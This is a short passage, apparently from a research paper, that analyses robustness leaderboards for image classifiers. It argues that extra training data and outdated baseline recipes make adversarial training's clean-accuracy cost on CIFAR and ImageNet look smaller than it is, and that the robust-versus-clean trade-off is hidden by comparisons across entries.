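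Even exact matches don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Many robust CIFAR networks trained on extra or generated images that the ordinary baselines didn't have, and the ImageNet baselines use the original training recipes although better ones exist. Both differences make the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is. Robust networks on these leaderboards seem to lose about 8 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under ℓ∞, and more on CIFAR-100.

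Comparisons across entries can also hide the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy that each network still faces. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the weight β in TRADES, one rose as the other fell. Yet the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the top ten are ahead by 8 and 5 points. The top entries tend to have larger networks and more data, which improve both kinds of accuracy.
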